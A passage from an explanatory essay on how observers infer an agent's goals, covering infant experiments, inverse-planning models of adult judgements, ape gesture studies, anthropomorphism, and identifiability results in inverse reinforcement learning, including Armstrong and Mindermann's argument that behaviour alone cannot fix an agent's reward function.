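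Gredebäck and Melinder looked for the same ability in younger babies by measuring their pupils, which tend to widen when something holds a person's attention. Twelve four-month-olds watched one adult feed another a piece of banana. The feeder moved the spoon to the back of the other adult's hand, and she leaned forward and ate from there. In one version a barrier blocked the way to her mouth, which gave the feeder a reason to use the hand, and in the other it stood off to the side. The babies' pupils widened more when the barrier was off to the side (p = 0.03), and ten of the twelve babies' pupils widened at least somewhat in that version. Only two of the babies had ever eaten from a spoon.

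When there was no barrier, however, the babies reacted the same way to food on the hand as to food in the mouth, whereas six-month-olds in an earlier study reacted differently to the two. The younger babies may have needed the barrier to make the options clear, or they may have thought the hand was the feeder's target. Twelve babies is also a very small sample. Most of these babies had watched people eat nearly every day for months, so Gredebäck and Melinder leave open whether the expectation of efficiency is inborn or learned from seeing many efficient actions.

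### When coming back again and again is not enough

If a thing keeps approaching the same object, most adults would guess that it wants the object, but babies often don't. When a box or a hand repeatedly approaches the only object in view, and the experimenter then adds a second object, babies between about 3 and 12 months old tend not to be surprised if the box or hand goes to the new one.

The usual explanation was that these babies attribute a goal to the agent but can't apply it once the options change, because an agent that went to the cylinder when it was the only object might prefer the tube once a tube is added. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, suspected instead that the babies had never attributed a goal, because repetition alone had given them too little evidence.

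One study showed 32 nine-month-olds an animated red block. For half of the babies, a wall stood in the block's way, and the block went around it to reach the only object on the screen. The other half saw the block take the same curved path with no wall. Then that object moved to the other side of the screen and a new one took its place. The babies who had seen the wall looked at the screen for an average of 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the familiar one. The other group looked for 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

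Neither group knew whether the block preferred one object to the other, so missing information about preferences can't explain why only one group had an expectation. But the wall may have mattered because the babies saw it as a second object that the block kept passing over in favour of its target. To test this, Hernik and Southgate ran another group with a shorter wall that no longer justified the detour. These babies did not look longer at the new object either (7.6 seconds against 9.7).

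This also casts doubt on the simplest reading of Woodward's test. A hand that reaches several times for one of two toys is both persistent and selective, and her results don't show which of these matters to the baby. The experiments with a single object suggest that much of the effect comes from selectivity.

Southgate and colleagues then looked for goal attribution in the brain. They used near-infrared light, which passes through a baby's skull and shows where the blood is carrying more oxygen. Nine-month-olds watched a red cone go around a barrier and collect either a blue cube or a green cylinder. After collecting the same object twice, the cone collected either that object again or the other one. Brain areas tend to respond less to something that repeats, so an area that represents the goal should respond more strongly when the cone collects the other object.

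An area at the front of the babies' left parietal lobe responded when the cone's target changed, and roughly the same area responds in the same way when adults watch someone's goal change. The cone's route varied separately from its target, so a new route can't account for the result. The final sample was only 18 babies, because another 22 were too restless or had unusable recordings. Every film included both a necessary detour and a choice between two objects, so we can't tell which of these the babies relied on.

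Babies' motor areas also become active when babies watch actions they can't perform. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe Southgate's explanation, in which the baby first identifies the goal from cues such as efficiency, then uses her motor system to predict what will happen next. The predicted movements can differ from the agent's real ones, as long as they would reach the same goal.

### Fitting the formula to people's judgements

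The infant experiments show whether babies expect one thing more than another, but they can't show how much weight observers give each piece of evidence. Baker and colleagues measured this in adults, using the simple mazes and "alien" figures described earlier. They compared people's ratings with the predictions of four rules that people might use.

Three of the rules are versions of inverse planning. In the first, the figure has one fixed goal. In the second, it has one goal at a time but may switch. In the third, it may have a subgoal to reach on the way to its final goal. The fourth rule is a shortcut in which the figure's goal is whatever it has just moved towards, regardless of the rest of its path.

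In the first experiment, 16 people watched a film of a figure crossing a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three possible goals, and rated how likely each goal was whenever the film paused. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the figure had been pursuing at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched a figure travel up to four times to a single visible goal, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each rule's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

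| What the rule assumes about the figure | Judging the goal during the path | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, possibly with an errand on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut did almost as well as the best rule in the first experiment, because a figure that walks straight to its goal is always moving towards it. The two rules' predictions differed when the maze had a wall with a gap in it. When the figure went around the wall and then took steps that led equally well to A or B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned that a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap. The shortcut gave A and B about equal ratings because it did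 not account for the figure's earlier choice to skip the gap.

The fixed-goal rule failed in the opposite way. When the figure went around the wall and then turned sharply towards B, people switched to B immediately, but the rule still favoured A because of all the earlier steps. In the third experiment, the rule always predicted the most direct route. But people who had seen the figure start from several places and pass through the same out-of-the-way square each time concluded that it wanted to go there, and expected it to do so again. They did not conclude this from a single small detour.

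No one rule was best in every experiment. People allowed for a change of mind in the first two experiments and for an errand in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers choose between kinds of goal as well as between goals, weighing how well each explanation fits against how complicated it is. Without some limit on complexity, an observer could explain any path by adding errands. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to figures whose goals concern another figure, such as helping it up a hill or getting in its way.

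The correlations are impressive, but the instructions had left participants little to infer about the aliens. The models assign a penalty of 1 to a step up, down or sideways, about 1.4 to a diagonal step, and 1 to standing still, so the route with the lowest total penalty is the shortest one, and standing still is wasteful. People's ratings matched the models only because they had apparently assumed much the same about an alien species, although nobody had told them so.

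In the second experiment, the instructions added that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. The best-fitting value of β, which measures how reliably the figure chooses the better action, was 0.5, compared with 2.0 in the first experiment. This warning may have made people trust the path less, which would be a sensible response to an unfamiliar agent. But people also had to judge an earlier moment, which is harder, and Baker and colleagues point out that this alone could have made them less certain.

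### Reading chimpanzees and bonobos

Real animals have goals, so a human observer can be wrong about them. Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested whether people with no experience of apes can tell what a gesturing ape is asking for. They put short videos of ten chimpanzee and bonobo gestures online, each with a drawing that made the movement easier to pick out, and asked people to choose the meaning from four options. One gesture was a big, loud scratch, which means "groom me". The analysis covered the 5,656 people who watched all 20 videos assigned to them.

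Random guessing would get 25 per cent right. People who saw only the videos got 52.1 per cent, and people who also read a line about the situation got 57.3 per cent. They beat chance on nine of the ten gestures. The exception was shaking an object, which can be a request for sex or grooming, or a demand to move away.

The line of context helped surprisingly little, and its effect in the full statistical analysis fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). But some videos already contained context. For example, an ape that strokes another's mouth is sometimes looking at food, and the researchers couldn't remove the food from the videos.

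Graham and Hobaiter consider the possibility that humans inherited their understanding of these gestures from an ancestor they shared with chimpanzees and bonobos six to seven million years ago. The heavy overlap between the gestures of different great apes supports this, as does the fact that children aged one to two use more than 50 ape gestures before they can talk. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, because apes use only about 12 per cent of the more than 1,000 gestures their bodies could make.

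But people could also have worked out the meanings, because humans and apes have similar bodies and want similar things from each other. Some gestures also resemble the action they are meant to bring about, as when one ape pushes another to get it to move. Graham and Hobaiter leave the question open, and their experiment couldn't have settled it, because chimpanzees and bonobos share recent ancestors with humans and also have similar bodies and social lives. An animal with a similar social life and a very different body would make a better test. The study couldn't even include gorillas and orangutans, because researchers have not yet established what their gestures mean.

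People's success with triangles and blocks shows that they can attribute goals without any shared ancestry, but those experiments mostly involve objects moving toward a destination. The efficiency principle explains little about an ape's loud scratch, which gets the ape nothing by itself and works only if another ape understands it. It helps the observer that the ape gestures in order to be understood, whereas an octopus hunting a crab has no reason to make its intentions clear.

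A score of 52 per cent probably also overstates what people could do unaided. They chose from four options, and without that list they would have had to think of goals such as grooming or climbing on someone's back themselves. More than 11,000 people started the experiment but did not finish it, and those who found the gestures baffling may have been more likely to give up.

The researchers used persistence to decide which answers were correct. They defined a gesture's meaning as the response that made the ape stop gesturing. If an ape scratches until another ape grooms it and then stops, it presumably wanted grooming. The observer does not need to resemble the animal much to use this method, but does need to spend many hours watching what happens after each gesture, which the people taking the online test never saw.

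### Goals that are not there

In Death Valley in California, heavy stones lie at the ends of long, almost straight tracks in the dry ground. They look as if they had been heading somewhere by the shortest route. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (Varella, 2018) uses them as an example of anthropomorphism, attributing a human form or mind to something that has neither. The stones move when thin sheets of ice melt beneath them and a light wind pushes them.

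Random movement can look purposeful too. Torabian and Grossman describe animations known as wolfpacks, in which several arrowheads move at random while always pointing at the same target. Viewers see them as hunting it. Pointing at the target is enough to create this impression, even though the arrowheads get no closer to it than they would by chance.

Varella argues that evolution made people oversensitive to signs of agency because that was the safer mistake. Mistaking wind in the grass for a predator wastes a little energy, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal. This is plausible but hard to test, and it explains why people make such errors better than which ones they make. Varella also cites the philosopher Francis Bacon, who complained much earlier that people find purposes everywhere in nature because of what humans are like, not what nature is like.

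An observer who sees goals in the stones should first have asked whether they are trying to do anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer could compare several explanations of why something moved: an agent was pursuing a goal, an animal was moving with no particular aim, or physical forces caused the movement. She would then look for a specific goal only to the extent that the first explanation fits better than the others. To do this well with the stones, she would need to know that ice and wind can move them.

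People can also misread an animal that does have goals and feelings, because its face misleads them. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth looks like it is grinning, but it is often frightened or giving way to another. A bottlenose dolphin appears to smile because of the shape of its jaw, even when it is ill. People are very quick to find faces, and Varella mentions a museum in Japan with over 1,700 rocks that look like human faces. An observer who sees a human expression is likely to assume it means what it would in a human.

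Similar misreadings probably occurred in the gesture experiment, where almost half of the answers were wrong. People's confidence was a poor guide to which answers might be wrong, with an average rating of 6.05 for gestures with one meaning and 5.88 for gestures that could mean different things at different times. In a close relative, an action's resemblance to a human one can be a good clue to its meaning, but an observer can't tell from the resemblance alone whether the two mean the same thing.

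### What the observer has to know

Efficiency, persistence and choice are more useful cues with unfamiliar agents because they don't depend on the agent looking or moving like a person. But to interpret them, an observer needs to know how much effort the agent's actions take and what else it could have done, and often has to guess both.

To judge whether a route is efficient, an observer has to know what makes a route hard for that agent. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe people's assumption of efficiency in terms of rewards and costs. Distance is a reasonable measure of effort in a maze, but not for a migrating stork. The stork circles over a field for several minutes, gains height and then glides on in its original direction. An observer who considers only distance will think it meant to visit the field, as Baker's participants thought a figure meant to visit a square it kept passing through.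 If she knows that flapping is exhausting and that warm air rising from the field lifts the bird without it, she will see that the stork was saving effort on its way south.

The observer also has to know which routes the agent could have taken. People in the maze experiment ruled out goal B because the figure had not used the gap. That inference fails if the figure is too wide to fit through the gap or can't see it.

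Persistence is informative when the agent could have stopped or done something else. A wind-up toy that keeps bumping into a wall is persistent, but it can do nothing else until its spring runs down. An observer would learn more by blocking an agent's way. An animal that wants what is behind a barrier will often try to go around it, and will stop trying once it gets there. For this test, the observer has to recognise success, which is easy when one ape starts grooming another but harder when she has no idea what would satisfy the agent. Even a hundred attempts are weak evidence that an agent cares very much if it loses almost nothing by trying again.

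To learn from an agent's choice, an observer needs to know what options the agent perceives. Two yellow flowers may look identical to her but have different ultraviolet markings that a bee can see, so she may not realise that the bee has chosen between them. Even when she can tell the options apart, she may not know the reason for the choice. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that someone who picks one object over another may want the first or be avoiding the second, and that researchers studying babies had usually assumed the former. An observer can test this by replacing the second object with something else. If the agent still picks the first, she has better grounds for thinking that it wants that object.

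An observer who doesn't know how much effort an agent's actions take can sometimes infer this from its behaviour. If she is sure that a stork is heading south, she can infer from its circling that there is rising air above the field. But she can do this only because she already knows the goal. If she has to infer both the goal and the effort, the circling fits a bird saving energy on its way south and a bird looking for frogs equally well.

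## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent wants?

An observer who doesn't know how much effort circling takes a stork may find out by watching more storks, but there may be a limit to what she can learn this way. Suppose she has seen what an agent does in every possible situation and knows exactly what each action leads to. Identifiability is the question of whether this evidence could, in principle, single out one reward function. She can come close to identifying one if she already knows that the agent is rational, but if she also has to work out how it makes decisions, its behaviour is consistent with every reward function.

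### What stays uncertain about a rational agent

An observer can't discover the units in which an agent measures reward. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the best action in each situation unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every number, provided the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. With a Boltzmann-rational agent, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so the observer can't tell an agent that badly wants door A from one that wants it less but chooses more carefully. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call this kind of ambiguity representational and consider it superficial, since the agent ranks its options in the same order whatever the units.

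Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing behaviour. Suppose a figure can reach door A by two routes. The corridor takes two steps. The garden takes three: onto a lawn, onto a bench and through the door. Each step has a reward of −1, so the corridor totals −2 and the garden −3. Now suppose the figure also gains 5 for getting onto the bench and loses 5 for leaving it. The three garden steps are then worth −1, 4 and −6, which still total −3. In both cases, a perfectly rational figure takes the corridor, and a figure that applies the Boltzmann rule to whole routes, with β at 1, takes it 73 per cent of the time. An observer therefore can't tell from the figure's choice of route whether the bench affects its rewards.

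In general, shaping attaches a number Φ, called a potential, to every situation:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step from now compared with the same reward now. In the garden, γ is 1 and Φ is 5 on the bench and 0 everywhere else. Whatever the agent gains by entering a situation, it loses on leaving, so the terms along a route cancel. If the task ends where the potential is 0, or goes on forever with γ below 1, the total changes only by the potential of the starting point, which the agent can't change.

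*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the proof for a Boltzmann-rational agent that takes future rewards into account. Shaping changes the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, and that amount cancels when the formula turns values into probabilities. The converse also holds. If two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities in the same environment, with the same γ and β, they differ only by a potential. Economists proved this in 2002, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gave the corresponding result for IRL.

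The ambiguity is therefore large, but we know its structure. With 100 situations and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The agent's choice probabilities place 300 independent constraints on them, which leaves one free number per situation.

The observer's choice among these reward functions matters because they predict the same behaviour only in the environment she has watched. Suppose a gardener removes the bench, so that a step forward from the lawn now leads straight through door A. If each step has a reward of −1, both routes now total −2, and the figure should take each of them half the time. An observer who had chosen the other reward function would still assign a value of 4 to stepping forward from the lawn. She would calculate that the garden route is worth 3 and expect the figure to take it 99 per cent of the time.

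Transport planners want to know how drivers will react to a new toll or a closed road. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward function can reproduce drivers' current routes and still be unreliable for predicting these reactions. In reviewing the field, they found little evidence on this so far from real interventions or from applying a model to a different road network.

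Economists usually remove the ambiguity by setting the value of one action in every situation beforehand. A well-known study of when to replace bus engines included the cost of a new engine in its model, so the other rewards could be inferred from behaviour. Kang calls this a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. But economists still have to get that value from something other than the agent's choices.

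Adversarial IRL is a machine-learning method designed to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. According to Kang, even perfectly successful training directly recovers only the agent's choice probabilities in another form. To get a reward from these, the reward must depend only on the situation, each action's outcome must be certain, the situations must be suitably connected, and the training must reach its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

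### Watching the agent somewhere else

If the observer also watches the figure in the altered garden and sees it use both routes equally often, she can reject the reward function that predicted 99 per cent. Cao and colleagues show that observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. Each environment has its own set of potentials that leave behaviour unchanged. Identification fails if some potential for the first environment and some potential for the second turn the true reward function into the same false one, because the false one then fits the agent's behaviour in both environments.

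Amin and Singh consider an observer who can choose the agent's environments. Such an observer can remove what they call experimental ambiguity, which comes from the limited tests the agent has faced. Their algorithm finds a reward function for d situations, to within an error of ε, using a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Doubling the number of situations adds a fixed number of environments to this bound. In a simple maze, an algorithm that chose its own environments did much better than methods that relied on a single one.

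These results are encouraging when the agent is known to choose well. But watching the figure in a second corridor would not show whether it usually takes the better step or the worse one, for the same reason that watching it for longer didn't.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if she knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, π, but nothing about the planner. She can already predict every action, so she would learn nothing more by watching. The policy also covers what the agent would say if someone asked what it wanted, because a situation in their model can include the agent's whole history. The answer is more behaviour, and the planner may be one that produces lies or self-deception.

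The observer's task is to split this policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair of these is a decomposition of the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, they define p as the planner that produces π no matter which reward function it receives.

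The man patting his pockets outside his front door could therefore want to get in, want to stay out or want nothing at all, since for each of these there is a planner that would have him pat his pockets. The observer can't use inverse planning to choose between these possibilities until she assigns a prior probability to each planner, because the likelihood of his behaviour given a reward function is an average over the possible planners, weighted by those probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

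The peculiar planner in the proof isn't the only one that causes trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit a policy perfectly but explain nothing about it. They are easiest to see with a figure in the corridor whose policy is always to step right, towards door A.

The first pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which outputs "step right" for any reward function. On this reading, the figure moves mechanically and has no preferences.

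In the second pair, the reward function gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, so a step right earns 1 and a step left earns 0. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which here is stepping right. Under this pair, the figure looks perfectly rational and wants only to step right.

For the third pair, Armstrong and Mindermann reverse the signs. A step right earns −1 and a step left earns 0, and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward. Because −1 is less than 0, this agent also steps right every time, even though it dislikes doing so.

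| Explanation of "always step right" | What the figure wants | What would help it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the shortest way to its goal | To reach door A | Opening door A |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Nothing |
| Greedy planner, reward for stepping right | To step right | A longer corridor |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for stepping right | To avoid stepping right | Stopping it |

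All four explanations predict the same steps, so an observer who only wants to predict the figure's movements can use any of them, but the choice matters to someone who wants to help the figure.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such a helper could do. A helper's regret is how much more reward it could have obtained for the agent, measured by what the agent really wants. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

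For example, a machine might have to open either door A or door B for the figure, and each door might be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to open a door worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. A machine that always opens door A risks that mistake. Choosing by coin toss keeps the average regret to at most 1, and no other policy has a lower worst-case average. A machine could do much better than a coin toss if it correctly assumed that the figure is very unlikely to hate the door it keeps walking towards, but that assumption would not come from the figure's behaviour.

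### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often have more explanations than they can test, so they prefer simple ones. Infinitely many curves pass through ten dots in a row, but most people would draw a straight line. It seems natural to prefer simple explanations of behaviour too, and to reject one in which an agent's planner makes it do whatever it hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. A million alternating zeros and ones are simple because a very short program can print them. Armstrong and Mindermann then compare the complexity of a policy with that of the pairs that produce it.

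A program for a planner and reward function pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy the pair produces. Adding one instruction to the pair's program, to run the planner on the reward function, gives a program for the policy. If the shortest program for a person's policy has a million symbols, a program for any pair that fits it must have nearly a million as well.

The degenerate pairs are hardly any longer than the policy. A programmer can write the indifferent planner by taking the program for the policy and adding an instruction to ignore the reward function. She can write the reward function for the greedy planner by taking the same program and adding an instruction to return 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The greedy planner is a short loop that finds the largest reward. For any policy, including a human one, all three degenerate pairs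 are therefore within a few symbols of the shortest possible pair.

The same method can also produce the opposite of a sensible explanation. If a planner p and a reward function R fit a person's behaviour, so does −R paired with a planner that flips the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The two sign changes cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. If the first pair describes someone who wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to cake, the second describes someone who wants to be ill but usually does what keeps them healthy. The programs for the two pairs are almost the same length.

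"Almost" leaves some room for argument, because a strict simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit. If the minus signs took ten bits, the prior would favour the original pair by about a thousand to one. But this advantage would depend on the programming language. Engineers often describe a problem in terms of costs to minimise, where economists would describe benefits to maximise, and a language built around costs could make the negated pair shorter. More observation would not change the odds, since both pairs fit everything the agent will ever do.

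The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is longer than the degenerate pairs. They point out that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to separate the number's influence from the buyer's actual tastes, for each person and each product, and account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information, because in two of them the agent never makes a mistake, and in the third it makes the worst possible one at every step.

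An agent's behaviour does not by itself show whether a choice reflects a preference or a bias. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a buyer in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the goods are worth to you. The seller describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour", and the buyer prefers one of the two. A high bid for the milk chocolate might reflect the buyer's taste or the effect of the word. An experimenter could swap the descriptions and measure how much the bids change, but she would still have to decide whether the word misled the buyer or whether he enjoys chocolate more when someone has called it sweet.

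### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, so the pair need not be more complicated than the policy. If people really have wants and make plans to satisfy them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those wants and plans. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, since a programmer would have to build them from it.

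A reader of Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences* gave an example from hockey. When the teams change ends after the first period, every player starts skating the other way. A description of the game that includes what each team wants needs only one small change, while a description of the players' movements has to be rewritten from scratch. Armstrong replied that people find descriptions based on wants simple because they already have a theory of other minds, and that an observer without one might not. He agreed that this was worth testing.

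The hockey example does suggest that simplicity can favour goals over a long list of movements. But it doesn't help with the minus signs, because we could explain the teams' behaviour when they change ends just as simply by saying that both teams hate to score and always choose the play they will like least.

Critics can also object that the argument would apply equally well to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and a degenerate explanation could have no starting conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. But physicists can set up different starting conditions and see what happens under the same laws. Nobody can do the equivalent with a person, which would mean changing the reward function while keeping the planner the same.

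### What the proof assumes

The results about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward function and every other pair has a very long description. In that language, a preference for short programs would immediately give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can carry out the simple operations above, such as flipping a sign, with little extra code. How little is a matter of intuition, and they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. With such a language, they can prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that a negated pair is about as simple as the original. Their earlier theorem that any reward function fits any policy doesn't depend on the choice of language.

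They also consider other measures of simplicity, including one that counts how long a program runs. This seems to count against the greedy pair, because the greedy planner has to consult the policy once for every available action, unless planners can read the code of a reward function. In that case, a programmer can add a shortcut that recognises this pair and runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function doesn't help either, since the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be, and nothing is simpler than a reward of zero. Requiring the two to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture can still meet this requirement, such as a figure that wants nothing in one half of the corridor and loves stepping right in the other.

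The implications for the methods engineers use are less clear. Engineers train a model on examples and discourage it from becoming too intricate (regularisation), rather than searching through all possible programs. Rohin Shah, who republished an early version of Armstrong's argument, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, although he takes it as a sign that regularisation would not be enough. Most IRL algorithms exclude anti-greedy planners because their designers allow only roughly rational ones. This removes the degenerate pairs, but it relies on a specific assumption about the agent, which may be wrong.

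### Adding a few obvious assumptions

Many people first respond to the theorem by suggesting that a little common sense would solve the problem. One of Armstrong's readers described picking up a knife in his kitchen and making a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. This seems enough to reject a reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed, and a few more such examples would seem to eliminate most of the absurd ones.

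Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to exclude, since it takes very little information to say that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But he worried about the many other reward functions that are wrong in less obvious ways. Another participant in the discussion considered the proposal that people's actions serve their goals better than random actions would. If people were unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, an algorithm relying on this rule would conclude that they wanted that future.

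The reader's example also depends on the assumption that people usually do what they want. Without it, his sandwich wouldn't be evidence against his wanting to be stabbed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. It determines what counts as an agent's want and what counts as its mistake, and observing the agent can't establish it. Their theorem doesn't rule out learning what people want with the help of such assumptions. The two hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will suffice, but nobody knows how many are needed.

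A related objection is that wants are like the files on a computer. A physicist could describe every transistor without mentioning a file, and could probably prove that the transistors are compatible with any set of files, but people would still find files useful. On this view, "she wants a cup of tea" is a useful summary of what someone is likely to do, even if it can't be uniquely derived from her behaviour.

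This is a good answer to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that people have no values, but it works less well for an observer who has to choose between summaries. People can agree about what is on a disk because programmers decided which patterns would count as a file and wrote software to display them. Defining wants as whatever a person's actions usually promote is a similar decision. It is sensible, but it is another normative assumption, and it would give the wrong answer for an agent whose actions usually defeat its own purposes.

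### Does it help to see the algorithm?

The theorem is about behaviour, so an observer might do better by looking inside the agent. Two programs can behave identically but work differently. One might calculate the distance to door A before each step, while another looks up the word "right" in a table. An observer who found the first program would have a reason to think that door A mattered to the figure.

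In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that even knowing an agent's complete algorithm is not enough to settle what it wants. He distinguishes between knowing what an agent does in every situation (black-box knowledge), knowing the steps that produce that behaviour (white-box knowledge), and also knowing which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and so on (structured white-box knowledge). Simplicity is a good guide from the black box to the white box, he thinks, because it removes useless steps, but it is a poor guide to which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. If someone erased the labels from a diagram of the agent, an observer could write "beliefs" where "preferences" used to be without changing anything else. She could also label nearly the whole diagram "preferences" and leave a tiny part to choose the actions, which gives her the greedy planner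 again.

Armstrong illustrates this with an agent whose whole algorithm fits in a few lines. The agent has two buttons and starts by pressing the first one repeatedly. Each time someone else uses a switch, the agent changes to the other button. After many turns, it shuts down.

An observer who knows all of this can still give three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch forces it to do something else, as brain surgery might. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or it may always want to press whichever button it is pressing, because the switch changes which one it enjoys. Another of Armstrong's readers objected that the puzzle is insoluble only because he has removed everything that would normally help solve it. If the agent were an animal and the switch made it less likely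 to survive, a biologist would say that the switch had damaged it. This is reasonable, but the biologist is assuming that a change probably hasn't revealed what an animal wanted all along if it makes the animal less likely to survive.

Armstrong and Mindermann nevertheless give an example in which knowing the algorithm does seem to help. They describe two programs for a poker player called Alice that make the same move, one apparently to win money and the other to lose it to her opponent. The difference is visible in the code, which has variables with names such as "card estimate" and "player estimate". They add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

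The two claims are compatible, because the names in Alice's program are labels of the kind that Armstrong erased from his diagram. Without them, an observer would have to find out what each quantity refers to, and she could make some progress by experiment. If a number inside the program rises and falls with the strength of Alice's cards but does not change with her opponent's behaviour, it is probably an estimate based on the cards. The observer could not have learned this from Alice's move alone, so by examining the algorithm she can rule out some explanations that fit Alice's behaviour in that hand.

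Showing by experiment that a number represents something the agent *wants* is much harder. In the program that calculates distances, the figure always takes the step that makes one number smaller. Two observers could agree about every line of the program and still disagree about whether that number measures something bad that the figure is keeping low or a pleasure that it is denying itself.

To choose between such readings, Armstrong would add assumptions about what preferences are like. For example, they should change more slowly than beliefs and be less affected by new observations. In humans, a red face and shouting usually mean anger, and a sudden change in someone's preferences tends to come with a personal crisis. Each assumption leaves fewer ways to label the diagram. At best, an algorithm would need only a few of them to find the preferences in a human brain, but preferences, beliefs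 and biases may be so entangled there that even a long list of examples would not separate them.

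## Why do people agree about each other's goals, and would an alien agree with them?

Most people find it hard to believe that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants, and Armstrong admits that he did too. An observer who watches the man on the doorstep decides that he wants to get in. He will probably agree if she asks him, and she will probably be right if she predicts that he will try the back door next. This would be very odd if her guess about what he wants were no better than countless others.

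Armstrong's answer is that she used more than his behaviour. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he proposes that humans have an "empathy module", a faculty for working out what other people want and how rational they are. By empathy he means insight into other people, not sympathy with them. The module supplies the normative assumptions that behaviour can't, and because humans have very similar modules, they make very similar assumptions. Armstrong writes this as a formula:

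E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

K is the person under observation, and h_K is a history of K's behaviour in ordinary circumstances. H and J are two other people. E_H is H's empathy module, so E_H(h_K) is what H concludes about K's wants from that behaviour, and E_J(h_K) is what J concludes from it. K's inner history, ȟ_K, includes deliberations that nobody else can see, and E_K(ȟ_K) is what K concludes about his own wants when he applies his own module to it. The sign ≈ means that these conclusions are approximately equal. In the doorstep example, the observer (H), a passing postman (J) and the man himself (K) all conclude that he wants to get in.

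Armstrong adds a second module, P, which uses the first module's conclusions to predict what people will do. The two evolved together, so he isn't surprised that the predictions are good.

If he is right, the agreement is real but proves less than it seems to. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch will also agree. When the man confirms that he wants to get in, he has better information than the observer, but he interprets it with the same kind of instrument. Successful prediction is stronger evidence, but it tests both modules together. If both modules represented people as the opposite of what they are, the errors would cancel, like Armstrong and Mindermann's two minus signs, and the predictions would still be correct.

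If a goal is an interpretation, it is unclear what an observer who misreads someone is wrong about. *Dehumanisation errors* (Armstrong, 2020) defines an error as a departure from a rough "universal human theory of mind", the way people generally infer wants from behaviour. Someone who sees a rival group as far more united and organised than it is makes an error by this standard. The standard is slightly imprecise, because no two people have identical theories of mind.

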